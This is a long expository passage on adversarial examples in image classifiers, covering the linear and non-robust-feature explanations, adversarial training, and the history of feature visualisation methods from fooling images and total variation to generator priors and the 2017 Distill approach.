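In 2013 nobody knew why adversarial examples exist. Szegedy and colleagues suggested that these examples might be extremely rare and yet lie close to every image, just as rational numbers lie close to every real number. They also calculated an upper limit on how much each of AlexNet's eight layers of weights could magnify a small change. The product of these limits is nearly 800,000. A limit that high allows for a lot of instability, but as they pointed out, it doesn't prove that any change is magnified that much.

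Goodfellow and colleagues proposed a simpler explanation, which needs only addition. Take a linear score w·x and add a change η to the input:

w·(x + η) = w·x + w·η

If no pixel value may change by more than ε, the change that raises the score most is η = ε sign(w), which raises each value with a positive weight and lowers each value with a negative one. With n inputs and weights of average size m, the score then rises by εmn. The effect on the score therefore grows with the number of pixels, even though the change to each pixel stays the same.

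An image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. Suppose every weight has a size of 0.01 and each value moves by 1/255, the smallest step in an ordinary image file, in the direction that raises the score. Each value contributes only about 0.00004, but together they shift the score by 150,528 × 0.01/255 ≈ 5.9. If the score is the dog logit minus the cat logit and starts at −3, it ends at 2.9, and with only those two classes the probability of "dog" goes from 0.05 to 0.95. If the values instead moved up or down at random, most contributions would cancel and the total would typically be about 0.015, so random noise has little effect.

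Deep networks aren't linear, but many consist of units that are linear over wide ranges. Goodfellow and his co-authors therefore approximated the network by its gradient at the image and took one step:

η = ε sign(∂J/∂x)

where J is the training loss for the correct label. They called this the fast gradient sign method. On MNIST, with ε = 0.25, it gave a deep network of piecewise linear units an error rate of 89.4%, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its wrong answers. On ImageNet, a step of 0.007 was enough to change GoogLeNet's answer for the image they published.

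They also tried the method on a linear classifier that told threes from sevens with a 1.6% error rate. A change of ε = 0.25 raised the error rate to 99%. For this model, η = ε sign(w) is exactly the best change within the limit, and activation maximisation under the same limit would return the same pattern. Yet the researchers found that people could not readily see how the pattern related to threes and sevens. Because the pattern is known to be optimal, this case shows that an unrecognisable picture need not be a sign of bad optimisation.

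The linear account could also explain why inputs altered to fool one model can fool another, since models that learn similar weights should be vulnerable to changes in the same directions. When the deep network and a linear classifier both misclassified a digit altered for the deep network, they chose the same wrong class 84.6% of the time. The figure was 54.3% for a model based on distances from learned centres, which behaves much less linearly.

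Later measurements count against the strict version of the linear explanation. A network of piecewise linear units divides the space of images into regions and is exactly linear within each one. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that inputs and their adversarial versions lie in different regions, and that moving in the adversarial direction crosses more region boundaries than moving in a random one. The paper concludes that this falsifies the assumption behind the linear explanation.

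It does rule out a single straight stretch from one image to the other. But the sum above works well enough if the gradient stays roughly the same along the way, and many small bends needn't change it much. Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2021), in *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks*, proved that this happens in a simple case. Their network has d inputs, k hidden units and random weights:

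f(x) = (1/√k) Σ_j a_j ψ(w_j·x)

where ψ is the nonlinear function and each a_j is +1 or −1. For an input of norm √d, the output and the norm of the gradient are both around 1 with high probability. The gradient also hardly changes over distances much smaller than √d. A single step with a norm of around 1 is therefore enough to change the sign of the output. Relative to the input, that step has a size of about 1/√d, or 1/388 for an image of 150,528 values. The theorem covers units that replace negative values with zero, provided that there are enough of them, even though their gradient is not smooth at the smallest scale.

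These networks are untrained, so the changes that flip their answers cannot exploit any pattern in data. A large number of inputs alone can evidently produce adversarial noise.

### Patterns that predict the class but that people cannot see

Trained networks may have a further weakness. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argued that many adversarial changes alter patterns that really do predict the class, although people can't see them. They define a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. For two classes with labels y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if

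E[y·f(x)] ≥ ρ for some ρ > 0

where E is the average over the data. It is also robust if it stays useful after the worst allowed change δ to each image:

E[min over δ of y·f(x + δ)] ≥ γ for some γ > 0

A useful feature that fails this condition is non-robust. Ordinary training rewards a classifier for using either kind.

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) uses an artificial data set to show why a classifier would rely on non-robust features. One input equals the correct label, +1 or −1, 95% of the time. Suppose there are 10,000 other inputs, each normally distributed around 0.03 for one class and −0.03 for the other, with a standard deviation of 1. Any one of them alone picks the right class about 51% of the time. But their average has a standard deviation of only 0.01, so its sign is right 99.9% of the time.

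An adversary who can shift every input by 0.06 moves the average from 0.03 to −0.03, and the classifier that was right 99.9% of the time is now almost always wrong. The same shift cannot change the sign of the strong input, so a classifier trained to resist such shifts will use that input and reach only 95% accuracy, while one trained for accuracy will use the weak inputs. Tsipras et al. proved that no classifier avoids this trade-off on these data. Any classifier that reaches 99% accuracy is right at most 19% of the time under attack.

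To test whether real photographs contain such features, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set with labels that look wrong. For each training image, they chose another class, added a small adversarial change that made a standard network assign the image to that class, and relabelled the image to match. A picture that still looked like a cat to a person might now have the label "dog". They then trained a new network on these images and tested it on ordinary, correctly labelled photographs.

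| Training set | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet, nine broad classes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered images, new class chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered images, new class chosen by a fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

With a fixed rule, every cat might be labelled "dog". A network that learned from the visible animal would call real cats dogs and score below the 10% that guessing gives on CIFAR-10. The new network got 43.7% right, so it must have learned something about real dogs from the adversarial changes. The random version is a slightly less clean test, because a little visible evidence for the new class may leak in with the change. Ilyas and his co-authors cite Gabriel Goh's estimate that this leakage accounts for a small amount of accuracy.

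Another of their experiments is closer to feature visualisation. For each training image, they started from an unrelated image and changed its pixels until a standard network's second-to-last layer gave nearly the same activations for both. The results mostly still looked like the unrelated image, but they gave each one the label of the training image it had been made to match. A new network trained on these images and labels reached good accuracy on real test photographs, even when its architecture differed from the first network's. Synthesised images can therefore contain enough information for a network to learn a class that people cannot see in them.

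So at least some of the noise in an unregularised picture is probably part of what the network uses on ordinary photographs. Ilyas and his co-authors argue that when feature visualisation builds in assumptions to make its explanations look natural, it hides features that the model relies on. They also argue that explanations of a standard network can't be both faithful and meaningful to people. If they are right, cleaning up a picture makes it easier to read but leaves out some of what it should explain.

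But some of the noise may not be of this kind. The relabelling test used small changes to real photographs, whereas activation maximisation may move far from any photograph and find responses that never matter on real ones. The random networks studied by Bubeck and colleagues had adversarial examples despite having no useful features. Ilyas and his co-authors themselves cite adversarial changes, constructed by Preetum Nakkiran, from which a new network could not learn to classify. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) distinguishes changes that use non-robust features from "adversarial bugs", which are blind spots specific to one set of weights.

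The invisible features may also be less strange than they seem. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) argues that some non-robust features respond to small patterns that look meaningless alone but occur together with recognisable ones, while others respond to artefacts of the data set. A viewer can't easily tell whether the noise in a given picture comes from fine texture, a data set artefact or a blind spot, and a regulariser that favours natural-looking images may well remove noise from all three sources.

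### Training the network instead of regularising the picture

Instead of cleaning up the picture, a researcher can train the network so that small changes no longer affect its answer. The usual method, adversarial training, looks for weights θ that solve

minimise over θ: E[max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of loss(x + δ, y; θ)]

For each batch of images, the algorithm finds changes that increase the loss as much as possible, then updates the weights using the altered images and their correct labels. Goodfellow and colleagues did this with their one-step method, giving equal weight to original and altered digits. The error rate on adversarial digits fell from 89.4% to 17.9%, and they noticed that the weights became more localised and easier to interpret.

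Later work used several gradient steps per image. In *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations* (2019), Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet for 110 epochs in batches of 256. For each image they began with a random change and took seven gradient steps of size 0.5, scaling the change down whenever its norm exceeded 3. On an image of 150,528 values, a norm of 3 is a root mean square change of about 0.008 per value, close to the distortion that had made AlexNet classify photographs as ostriches.

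The first sign that this would help with pictures came from gradients. Tsipras and colleagues plotted the gradient of the loss at each pixel. For standard networks it looked like noise, while for robust ones it followed edges and other visible parts of the object, with no processing beyond scaling and clipping. They then made adversarial examples, allowing much larger changes to the image than in training. On standard networks the results looked like noisy versions of the original, but on robust ones they often looked like another class. They described the gradient work as only exploratory.

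Engstrom and his co-authors applied activation maximisation to units in the second-to-last layer of a ResNet-50. They took 200 gradient steps of size 1, starting from noise or a photograph, without a regulariser. They limited the distance from the starting image to 1,000, but this hardly restricted the result, since two valid images of this size are at most 388 apart. On the standard network, the results mostly looked like the starting image or abstract patterns. On the robust network, they contained easily recognisable features, such as stripes, and the same unit produced the same kind of feature from different starting images. For two randomly chosen units, the test photographs that activated them most contained the same features as the synthesised pictures.

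They compared these results with regularised pictures of VGG16, a standard network that they thought gave the best pictures of any modern design. Randomly shifting and rotating the image during the search improved VGG16's pictures, but they were still much harder to recognise than the robust network's unregularised ones. *Fast Training of Deep Neural Networks Robust to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) reports similar results with one-step adversarial training, which needs less computation. The robust network's patterns were often recognisable and persisted across random starts, while the standard network's looked like noise.

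In *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier* (2019), Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues did the same for whole classes and produced fairly realistic images of ImageNet categories. They drew each starting image from a Gaussian distribution fitted to real images of the class, then took 60 steps of size 1, staying within a distance of 40 from the starting image. That limit is about 0.1 per pixel value, so the broad layout of colours may owe much to the starting image, and therefore to the photographs of the class. But when they started from photographs of other classes and raised the limit to 300, the results still resembled the target class, so the classifier must have supplied much of the content.

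Santurkar and her co-authors also scored the images on two standard measures. On the Inception Score, which is higher when another classifier labels the images confidently and the set is varied, they got 259, against 233 for BigGAN, a leading image generator of the time. On the Fréchet Inception Distance, which compares generated images with real ones and for which lower is better, they got 36.0 against BigGAN's 7.4. They suggested that the images are in effect adversarial examples, which tend to transfer between networks, so the second classifier may be confident for the wrong reasons. This is a reason to be wary of using one network to judge pictures made with another.

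Readable gradients can arise without adversarial training. Kaur and colleagues also found them with randomised smoothing, which makes a classifier robust by combining its answers over many noisy copies of an image. In *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?*, Ganz, Kawar and Elad (2022) tested the reverse relationship by training classifiers to have gradients that match human perception, and the classifiers became significantly more robust.

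### Which network do the pictures describe?

Engstrom and his co-authors present their pictures as based fully on the model, since no regulariser steers the search. But they also describe robustness as a prior, an assumption built into the features a network can learn. Adversarial training moves that assumption from the search into the weights, so the picture may faithfully represent a different network from the one someone wanted to understand.

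On ImageNet, the standard ResNet-50 of Engstrom and colleagues was 76.13% accurate on ordinary images and 0.13% on adversarial ones, while the robust version scored 57.90% and 35.16%. Tsipras and colleagues attribute this kind of trade-off to robust classifiers learning "fundamentally different" representations. If the standard network gets its extra 18 points partly from features that the robust one does not use, pictures made from the robust network cannot show those features. A clear picture of a dog from the robust network is therefore weak evidence about how the standard network recognises dogs.

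The pictures may also reflect the training data more than how the classifier tells classes apart. *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* (2023) compared the gradients of robust models with the direction of change that would make an image more probable as a member of the data set. On CIFAR-10, the two became more alike as robustness increased to an intermediate level, and then less alike as it increased further. Following such a gradient would make an image look more natural whether or not the added details matter to the classifier's decision.

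Even so, a picture of a robust network can reveal something specific about that network. Santurkar and colleagues trained one to distinguish horses from zebras, limiting the change to each pixel value instead of the overall norm of the change. When they altered zebra photographs to raise the "horse" score, the result was not a plausible horse, and they concluded that the model appeared to associate horses with blue sky. A regulariser designed to produce natural-looking horses might have hidden this. The objection is therefore much weaker for someone who actually uses the robust network, although on ImageNet in 2019 this meant accepting that drop in accuracy.

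It is unclear how much better people understand robust networks. *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020), a review of the field, notes that claims about the human-like features of robust vision models rest mostly on visualisations, and asks for a rigorous definition of alignment with human perception.

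## Unrecognisable images and the search for natural-looking ones, 2014 to 2016

Before anyone used adversarial training to make pictures clearer by changing the network, researchers kept the network fixed and changed the search. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, showed why the search needed changing by producing images that look like static or abstract patterns to people, but that a classifier assigns to a named class with near certainty. They called these fooling images. Unlike adversarial examples, fooling images need not be close to any photograph.

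### Fooling a classifier

Most of the fooling images came from an evolutionary algorithm, which needs no gradients. The algorithm keeps the best image found so far for each class. At each step it picks one of these images, alters it at random and runs the result through the classifier. If the classifier gives the altered image a higher probability for some class than that class's current best, the altered image replaces it.

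The researchers stored the images in two ways. The direct method mutates every pixel value independently, which produces something like television static. The indirect method uses a small network that takes a pixel's coordinates and returns its colour. This network uses functions such as sine waves and Gaussian curves, so its images contain stripes, symmetry and repeated motifs. The researchers had hoped for recognisable images because users of the website Picbreeder had already bred some with the indirect method.

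On MNIST digits, both versions reached a median probability of 99.99% within 200 generations, with images that look nothing like digits. The results for AlexNet on the 1,000 ImageNet classes were more mixed:

| Images | Median probability of the top or target class |
| --- | --- |
| Static, after 20,000 generations | 21.59% |
| Patterns, after 5,000 generations | 88.11% |
| Real validation photographs, all | 60.3% |
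| Real photographs, classified correctly | 86.7% |
| Real photographs, misclassified | 33.7% |

The paper's abstract gives a confidence of 99.99%, which is true of the digits and the best images synthesised for ImageNet classes, but not of the typical one. Static reached at least 99% confidence for 45 classes but failed for most. The patterns typically scored about as high as photographs that the network classifies correctly.

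The researchers also used gradient ascent, starting from the average training image plus a little noise and following the gradient of the class probability until that probability reached 99.99%. The resulting images were mostly unrecognisable. According to the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), the researchers also showed in a talk that classifying fooling images through a mobile phone gave the same result.

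Many of the patterned images make some sense once the viewer knows the class. The "baseball" has red stitching on white, and the "starfish" has orange against blue. Removing some copies of a repeated motif often lowered the class probability slightly. The researchers took this as a sign that such networks learn local features rather than the overall structure of objects. A second AlexNet, trained from different random weights, gave the same top class as the first to 64% of the images, but both networks gave that class a probability of at least 99% for only 6%.

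Nguyen and colleagues argued that fooling images arise because a classifier learns P(c|x), the probability of class c given the image x. This divides the whole space of possible images into classes, and photographs occupy only a tiny part of that space. An image can therefore lie deep inside the "baseball" region but far from every photograph of a baseball. A model that also learned p(x), the probability of the image itself, could give such an image a low value.

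They also tried retraining the classifiers with fooling images as an extra class. On MNIST, after 15 rounds, the last network still gave new fooling images a median probability of 99.15%. On ImageNet, one round reduced the median for patterned images from 88.1% to 11.7%. But the retrained network also put 45 of 70 recognisable Picbreeder images in the extra class, so it had partly learned to detect the style of the images.

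After these results, a high activation no longer counted as an explanation by itself. Later papers on activation maximisation cite fooling images as a reason to add a prior, an assumption about what natural images look like.

### Total variation

Mahendran and Vedaldi (2014), in *Understanding Deep Image Representations by Inverting Them*, introduced a penalty that many later searches adopted. They were working on a related problem, which was to take the activations that a photograph produces in some layer and find an image that reproduces them. Their penalty on an image with pixel values x_ij is

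TV(x) = Σ_ij ((x_i,j+1 − x_ij)² + (x_i+1,j − x_ij)²)^(β/2)

which compares each pixel with its neighbours to the right and below. For colour images, they added up the penalties for the three channels. A second penalty, the sum of the sixth powers of the pixel values, kept brightness within a normal range. In *Visualizing Deep Convolutional Neural Networks Using Natural Pre-Images* (2015), they applied the same penalties to activation maximisation.

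The table compares two patches made of the same nine values. Pixels at the right and bottom edges have no neighbour on that side, so the missing difference counts as zero.

| Patch (rows separated by slashes) | Sum of squares | TV, β = 1 | TV, β = 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Smooth: 1 2 3 / 1 2 3 / 1 2 3 | 42 | 6 | 6 |
| Noisy: 1 3 1 / 3 1 2 / 2 3 2 | 42 | 13.1 | 29 |

The L2 penalty of Simonyan and colleagues is the same for both patches, while total variation is much higher for the noisy one.

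Each value of β has its own side effect. A row of pixels can jump from dark to light, as in 0 0 4 4 4, or change gradually, as in 0 1 2 3 4. With β = 1, the penalty is 4 for both rows. Abrupt changes are penalised no more than gradual ones, so the search can pack them into tiny spots, which Mahendran and Vedaldi saw as "spikes" in their reconstructions. With β = 2, the penalty is 16 for the jump and still 4 for the gradual change. This removed the spikes but washed out the edges of objects.

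They also measured how much the penalty reduced accuracy. For the last layer of AlexNet, increasing the penalty's weight from 0.5 to 50 raised the mismatch between the reconstructed and original activations from 5.3% to 8.5%. They chose 50 anyway because the images were easier to interpret. With a much weaker penalty, reconstructions were very accurate but barely resembled natural images.

### Decay, blur and clipping

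Yosinski, Clune and colleagues (2015), in *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization*, put the prior into the update rule:

x ← r(x + η ∂f/∂x)

where r is an operation that cleans up the image after each step. This allows operations that are hard to write as a penalty. They combined several:

- Decay multiplies every pixel by 1 − γ for a small γ, which works like the L2 penalty and is no better at removing speckle.
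- Gaussian blur replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its surroundings. It removes speckle, and sharp edges with it.
- Clipping sets the pixels with the smallest values to zero. It leaves the parts of the image that the search has drawn most strongly, but it may also erase faint context.

The supplement to the fooling paper gives settings for an early version. With γ = 0.01 and no other operation, the average class probability was 98.6%. Another run used γ = 0.001, a blur of radius 0.3 after every step, and clipping of the 20% of pixels with the smallest norms. With slightly more blur and a smaller step size, some of the pictures became clearer, even though many classes never reached 99%.

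### Shifts, scales and filters

The Google blog post *Inceptionism* (Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka, 2015) made such pictures famous. Its technique, which became known as DeepDream, starts from a photograph and strengthens whatever a chosen layer already responds to, so that clouds gradually turn into animals. The post also shows pictures of single classes generated from noise.

The method uses jitter and a series of image sizes. Jitter shifts the image by a random number of pixels before each step and shifts it back afterwards. This favours patterns that raise the activation at nearby positions too, because patterns that do so at only one exact position get inconsistent gradients and tend to cancel out. The search starts on a small version of the image, then enlarges the result and continues. In the code that Google released, it took ten steps at each of four sizes, increasing by a factor of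 1.4, with shifts of up to 32 pixels.

Working at several sizes makes large shapes easier to draw, but the search can also add the same motif at every size, which is why DeepDream images are full of eyes within eyes. The benefit of jitter is less certain. In *Multifaceted Feature Visualization*, Nguyen and colleagues judged pictures made with total variation alone to be as good as those made with both total variation and jitter.

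The pictures generated for the dumbbell class in *Inceptionism* also contained muscular arms, and the authors concluded that the network had not separated the dumbbell from the person lifting it. Total variation or jitter would be unlikely to produce an arm on its own, so the arms are good evidence of what the network had learned.

Another method, which the Distill article credits to Audun Øygard (2015), blurs the gradient instead of the image. The update becomes x ← x + η B(∂f/∂x), where B is the blur. Over a long search, both useful detail and persistent noise can then build up. Suppose that, before blurring, each step would add 1 to the strength of a fine pattern, and that the blur halves fine patterns. Blurring the image after each step gives strengths of 0.5, 0.75, 0.875 and so on, never passing 1. Blurring the gradient adds 0.5 at every step, so the strength reaches 50 after 100 steps.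 *Understanding Regularization to Visualize Convolutional Neural Networks* (2018) later combined a related way of smoothing updates with a penalty on the image's derivatives.

Mike Tyka (2016) used a bilateral filter, which averages a pixel mainly with neighbours of similar brightness. The weight of neighbour j in the new value of pixel i is

w_ij = exp(−d_ij²/2σ_d²) · exp(−(x_i − x_j)²/2σ_r²)

where d_ij is the distance between the pixels and the two σ's set how quickly the weight falls with distance and with difference in brightness. Consider a pixel of brightness 100 with neighbours of 104 and 200, each with a distance weight of 0.5. A Gaussian blur changes the pixel to 126. With σ_r = 20, the bilateral filter gives the bright neighbour almost no weight and changes the pixel to 101, so the edge survives. By the same arithmetic, however, the filter smooths away faint texture such as fur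 and leaves high-contrast speckle alone.

These filters act locally, so they cannot stop the search from repeating an object, such as an ostrich head, across the image. "Multifaceted Feature Visualization" proposes centre-biased regularisation to reduce this repetition. The method first uses heavy smoothing to produce one blurry object in the middle, then sharpens the image, updating the central pixels in more steps than those at the edge. The resulting pictures contain far fewer repeated fragments, but their layout partly reflects the researchers' choice to favour the centre.

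### Several pictures for one unit

Some fragments don't fit together because they belong to different kinds of image. An image optimised for "bell pepper" may contain part of a red pepper in one corner and part of a green one in another. Wei, Zhou and colleagues (2015), in *Understanding Intra-Class Knowledge Inside CNN*, tried to synthesise each kind separately.

They first made six versions of a photograph in lurid colours, by starting searches from the photograph with its colour channels shuffled. Each version's activations in the last convolutional layer differed from the original's by less than 1%. Those activations therefore hardly determine the overall colours, and a picture's colours may come mainly from the starting image and the prior. To get natural colours, they added a penalty for the distance between each patch of the picture and the most similar patch in a collection of real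 ones. For class pictures, they could take the patches from photographs of the same class, in which case natural colours reflect the photographs more than the network.

To separate the kinds, they clustered the training images of a class by their activations in the second-to-last layer. They then allowed the gradient to flow only through the units that were active for one cluster. If M₅, M₆ and M₇ are masks with a 1 for every active unit and a 0 for every inactive one, the gradient of the class logit is

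∂S_c/∂x = w_c M₇ W₇ M₆ W₆ M₅ ∂Φ/∂x

where the W's are weight matrices, w_c holds the last layer's weights for class c, and Φ holds the activations of the last convolutional layer. Replacing M₇ with the mask of a cluster of close-ups, for example, favours a close-up. With M₅ they could also restrict the search to part of the image. For "monastery" this gave domes at the top, windows in the middle and doors at the bottom, while "terrier" gave a dog's head everywhere.

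The multifaceted method leaves the gradient alone and changes the starting image:

1. Run the roughly 1,300 training images of a class through the network and record the 4,096 activations of the second-to-last layer for each.
2. Reduce each list to 50 numbers with principal component analysis, then to two with t-SNE, a method that places similar items close together on a map.
3. Divide the map into ten clusters with k-means.
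4. Average the 15 images nearest the centre of each cluster.
5. Run activation maximisation from each average, with total variation and jitter.

For hidden units, the researchers used the 1,000 validation images or patches that activated the unit most. The pictures of "movie theater" include rows of seats and a façade at night. For one hidden unit, the synthesised image mixed a turtle and a scuba diver. The photographs that activated it most also included whales and sharks, so the researchers suggested that it might detect "something underwater".

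Nguyen and colleagues partly tested how much the starting image contributes. Searches from single photographs of ostriches kept the type of scene but redrew the birds and added more of them. Searches from stuffed or cut peppers produced whole ones. For some hidden units, average images that showed a photocopier and a truck both turned into a yellow dog. The starting image therefore influences the result but doesn't fully determine it. The researchers chose the number of clusters by hand, so ten pictures do not mean that a unit responds to ten kinds of thing. In some of the "grocery store" pictures, the network gave a higher probability to "fig" or "custard apple" than to "grocery store", much as it might with a real photograph of a fruit stall.

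### Letting a second network draw

Handmade priors describe only simple properties, such as smoothness. *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks* (Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues, 2016) used a learned prior instead. Its method, DGN-AM, uses a generator, a network that turns a list of numbers (a code) into an image. The search changes the code instead of the pixels, so it can reach only images that the generator can produce.

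Dosovitskiy and Brox (2016) introduced the generators in *Generating Images with Perceptual Similarity Metrics based on Deep Networks*. They ran each photograph through a version of AlexNet, used the sixth layer's activations as the code, and trained a generator to reconstruct the photograph from that code. The generator was rewarded for matching the photograph's pixels, matching its activations in an earlier layer, and fooling a discriminator, a network that learns to tell generated images from real ones.

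With the generator G and the unit's activation f both fixed, DGN-AM looks for the code

h* = argmax f(G(h)) − λ‖h‖

with λ = 0.005. At each step, the gradient flows back from the unit through the classifier to the image, and from there through the generator to the code. The method also limits each number in the code to between zero and three standard deviations of its usual activation, which improved the images substantially.

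The pictures looked far more like photographs than any earlier ones. The researchers chose the settings that gave the best-looking images, and they found no correlation between how strongly an image activated its unit and how recognisable it was. The method had trouble with human and animal faces, and it tended to produce nearly the same picture from every starting point. For "cardoon", a thistle-like plant, this was a close-up of a flower on a green background. It resembled the photographs that activated the unit most, but it didn't show the variety within the class.

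### Balancing the class against the prior

To get more variety, Nguyen, Clune and colleagues (2016), in *Plug & Play Generative Networks*, treated the search as drawing samples from the images of a class. By Bayes' rule,

p(x|c) ∝ p(x) P(c|x)

so a likely image of class c must be both plausible as an image and convincing to the classifier. Taking logarithms and following the gradient gives the update

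x ← x + ε₁ ∂log p(x)/∂x + ε₂ ∂log P(c|x)/∂x + noise(ε₃)

The ε₁ term moves the image towards more typical images of any class, and the ε₂ term moves it towards images with a higher probability of class c. The last term adds random noise with standard deviation ε₃, so the search keeps moving between different images instead of settling on one.

Earlier methods are special cases of this rule. Setting ε₁ = 0 gives fooling images. Using an L2 penalty amounts to assuming that pixel values follow a Gaussian distribution around the average image. ε₁ then acts like the λ of Simonyan and colleagues, so a larger value lowers the contrast.

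Nobody has a formula for p(x), but the update needs only its gradient. A denoising autoencoder trained with noise of standard deviation σ supplies an estimate:

∂log p(x)/∂x ≈ (R(x) − x)/σ²

where R(x) is the cleaned image. If x is a speckled cat and R(x) a clean one, the difference points from the less probable image to the more probable one.

On pixels, this gave blurry images that hardly changed over hundreds of steps. The researchers therefore applied the rule to the generator's code:

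h ← h + ε₁(R(h) − h) + ε₂ ∂log P(c|G(h))/∂h + noise(ε₃)

The best version computed R(h) by generating the image G(h) and encoding it again with the same sixth layer. It used ε₁ = 10⁻⁵, ε₂ = 1 and ε₃ = 10⁻¹⁷. The samples for "volcano" included snowy peaks, lava and night skies. For a hidden unit that earlier work had called a face detector, the method produced human faces, dog faces and houses with windows like eye sockets. The houses suggest that the network might mistake some houses for faces, which someone could check with photographs.

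A separate classifier recognised 59.6% of the class images, against 76.1% of real photographs. The prior did not prevent all fooling images. When the researchers replaced the classifier with an image-captioning network, some unrecognisable images still scored highly.

They also varied ε₁ while generating images of planetariums. At zero, the search stayed on nearly the same image, and at small values it moved from one planetarium to another. At the largest value, the prior overrode the class and the search drifted through generic images. Such images may look realistic but show nothing about the "planetarium" unit.

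### Which details come from the network?

A stronger prior makes the synthesised image more lifelike, but it also makes it harder to tell where a detail came from. Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues argue that grass in an image synthesised for the "lawn mower" unit is better evidence that the unit responds to grass than a photograph of a mower on a lawn would be. That argument holds for a search over pixels with a weak prior, but a generator trained on photographs may have learned to draw grass around mowers, so the grass could appear even if it adds nothing to the activation. *"I know it when I see it"* (2017), an essay on interpretability, accordingly calls regularisation a further "pre-interpretation" of the network.

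Nguyen and colleagues tested this directly by training three networks, each on 2,000 classes. Half were the ordinary ImageNet classes and half altered copies. The copied images had their quarters shuffled for one network, their colour channels swapped for another, and were blurred for the third. The same generator, trained only on normal photographs, then produced images for all the classes. Those for altered classes showed cut-up objects, swapped colours or washed-out detail, while those for ordinary classes often looked normal. In another test, the researchers split five classes, such as "school bus", into standard views and all other images, and retrained the network. The generated images for the standard views now showed whole buses and standing terriers, unlike the earlier ones.

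These tests show that the generator does not force every picture to look like a normal photograph. They are less informative about small details, because the alterations were large and the researchers judged the results by eye.

Other results in the same paper suggest that the generator considerably influences the pictures. Picture quality was lower for GoogLeNet and lower still for ResNet-50, although both are more accurate than the AlexNet variant that supplied the generator's codes. The researchers point out that gradients may also pass less well through deeper networks. Either way, a worse picture from ResNet-50 does not mean that it has learned less about the class. The researchers also trained a network on only 10% of ImageNet, and it classified 20.2% of validation images correctly. Its pictures were worse than those of a fully trained network but still recognisable. The researchers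 saw this as evidence that the generator works with poorly trained networks, but one would also expect this result if the generator supplied much of the realism.

The choice of generator also affects whether a picture shows a whole object. Generators that worked from convolutional layers produced repeated fragments, while the one that worked from the sixth layer produced coherent scenes. In 2014 Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune inferred from fooling images that networks largely ignore overall structure. In 2016 they and their co-authors inferred from the generator's pictures that networks capture much of it, and cited the shuffled quarters as evidence that the structure did not come from the generator. But the network in that test was trained to distinguish ordinary images from shuffled copies of the same classes, so it had to learn about layout. Training only on the usual 1,000 classes does not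 require this, so more of the structure in such a network's pictures could come from the generator.

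## The Distill method of 2017

Nguyen and colleagues produced lifelike pictures with a generator, which made it hard to tell what the generator had contributed. *Feature Visualization*, the 2017 article by Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, returned to searching without a learned model of images. Its clearest pictures came mostly from changing how the search moves through the space of images.

The article places all regularisers on a spectrum, from no regularisation, which gives adversarial noise, to dataset examples. Stronger regularisation makes the images more realistic but also more likely to show things that merely accompany what the unit detects. The article's own method falls somewhere in the middle.

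The pictures show features of GoogLeNet, which later articles call InceptionV1. Its main layers run from mixed3a, near the input, to mixed5b, near the output. Google's post announcing *Feature Visualization* describes a progression through the layers from edges to textures, patterns and parts of objects.

### What to maximise

Let h[x, y, z] be the activation of channel z at position (x, y) in some layer. The article lists five objectives:

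| Objective | Quantity to maximise |
| --- | --- |
| Neuron | h[x, y, z] at one position |
| Channel | h[x, y, z] summed over all positions |
| Layer (DeepDream) | h[x, y, z]² summed over all positions and channels |
| Class logit | S_c |
| Class probability | P_c |

Most of the article's pictures use the channel objective. It rewards the same pattern at every position, so the picture tends to fill with copies, and this repetition comes more from the objective than from the network. The layer objective, which DeepDream uses, maximises the squares of the activations. The slope of h² is 2h, so an activation of 5 gets a slope of 10 and an activation of 1 gets a slope of 2, and the strongest responses grow fastest. For classes, the group preferred logits to probabilities, for the reasons covered earlier.

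The main argument for optimising is that it separates what causes a response from what accompanies it. A second argument is that it is flexible. A researcher can ask how a picture would have to change for another unit to respond as well, or follow one unit's picture as the network trains. For example, maximising the sum of a "black and white" unit and a "mosaic" unit gave a black and white mosaic. Researchers might not be able to answer such questions from a collection of photographs.

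The causal argument shows only that the things in a picture can excite the unit. The article relies on dataset examples to check whether they are what excites it in photographs.

### One source of the noise

Without a regulariser, fine meaningless patterns dominated the group's pictures, even when they tuned the learning rate carefully. They did not fully understand why, but they thought strided layers were an important part of the explanation. A strided layer moves its filter by more than one pixel at a time, which makes the next layer smaller.

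Take a row of seven pixels and a filter that adds up three neighbours and moves two pixels at a time. It produces three outputs, from pixels 1–3, 3–5 and 5–7. Pixels 3 and 5 contribute to two outputs and the others to one, so the gradient of the total is

1, 1, 2, 1, 2, 1, 1

The filter gives its three pixels equal weight, but the search brightens pixels 3 and 5 twice as fast as the rest because neighbouring filter positions overlap there. In two dimensions, the same overlap produces a checkerboard. This pattern raises the activation because pixels that count twice have more effect, and nothing in the objective penalises it. Pooling layers that keep only the largest value in each window add more noise because they send the whole gradient to one pixel per window.

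### Searching over waves instead of pixels

Øygard's blurring of the gradient slowed the growth of fine patterns without preventing it. Olah and his co-authors recognised this as preconditioning, a standard technique that changes the coordinates in which an optimiser takes its steps. Mordvintsev had already found that evening out the frequencies in the gradient had a dramatic effect on pictures of units.

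Their coordinates come from the Fourier transform, which describes an image as a sum of waves, or patterns of light and dark stripes of different widths and angles. A wave's frequency is the number of times it repeats across the image. The search adjusts a list of numbers z, from which the image follows:

x = C F⁻¹(s · z)

Here s is a fixed scale for each frequency, F⁻¹ is the inverse Fourier transform, which adds up the waves, and C is a matrix that mixes three colour channels into red, green and blue.

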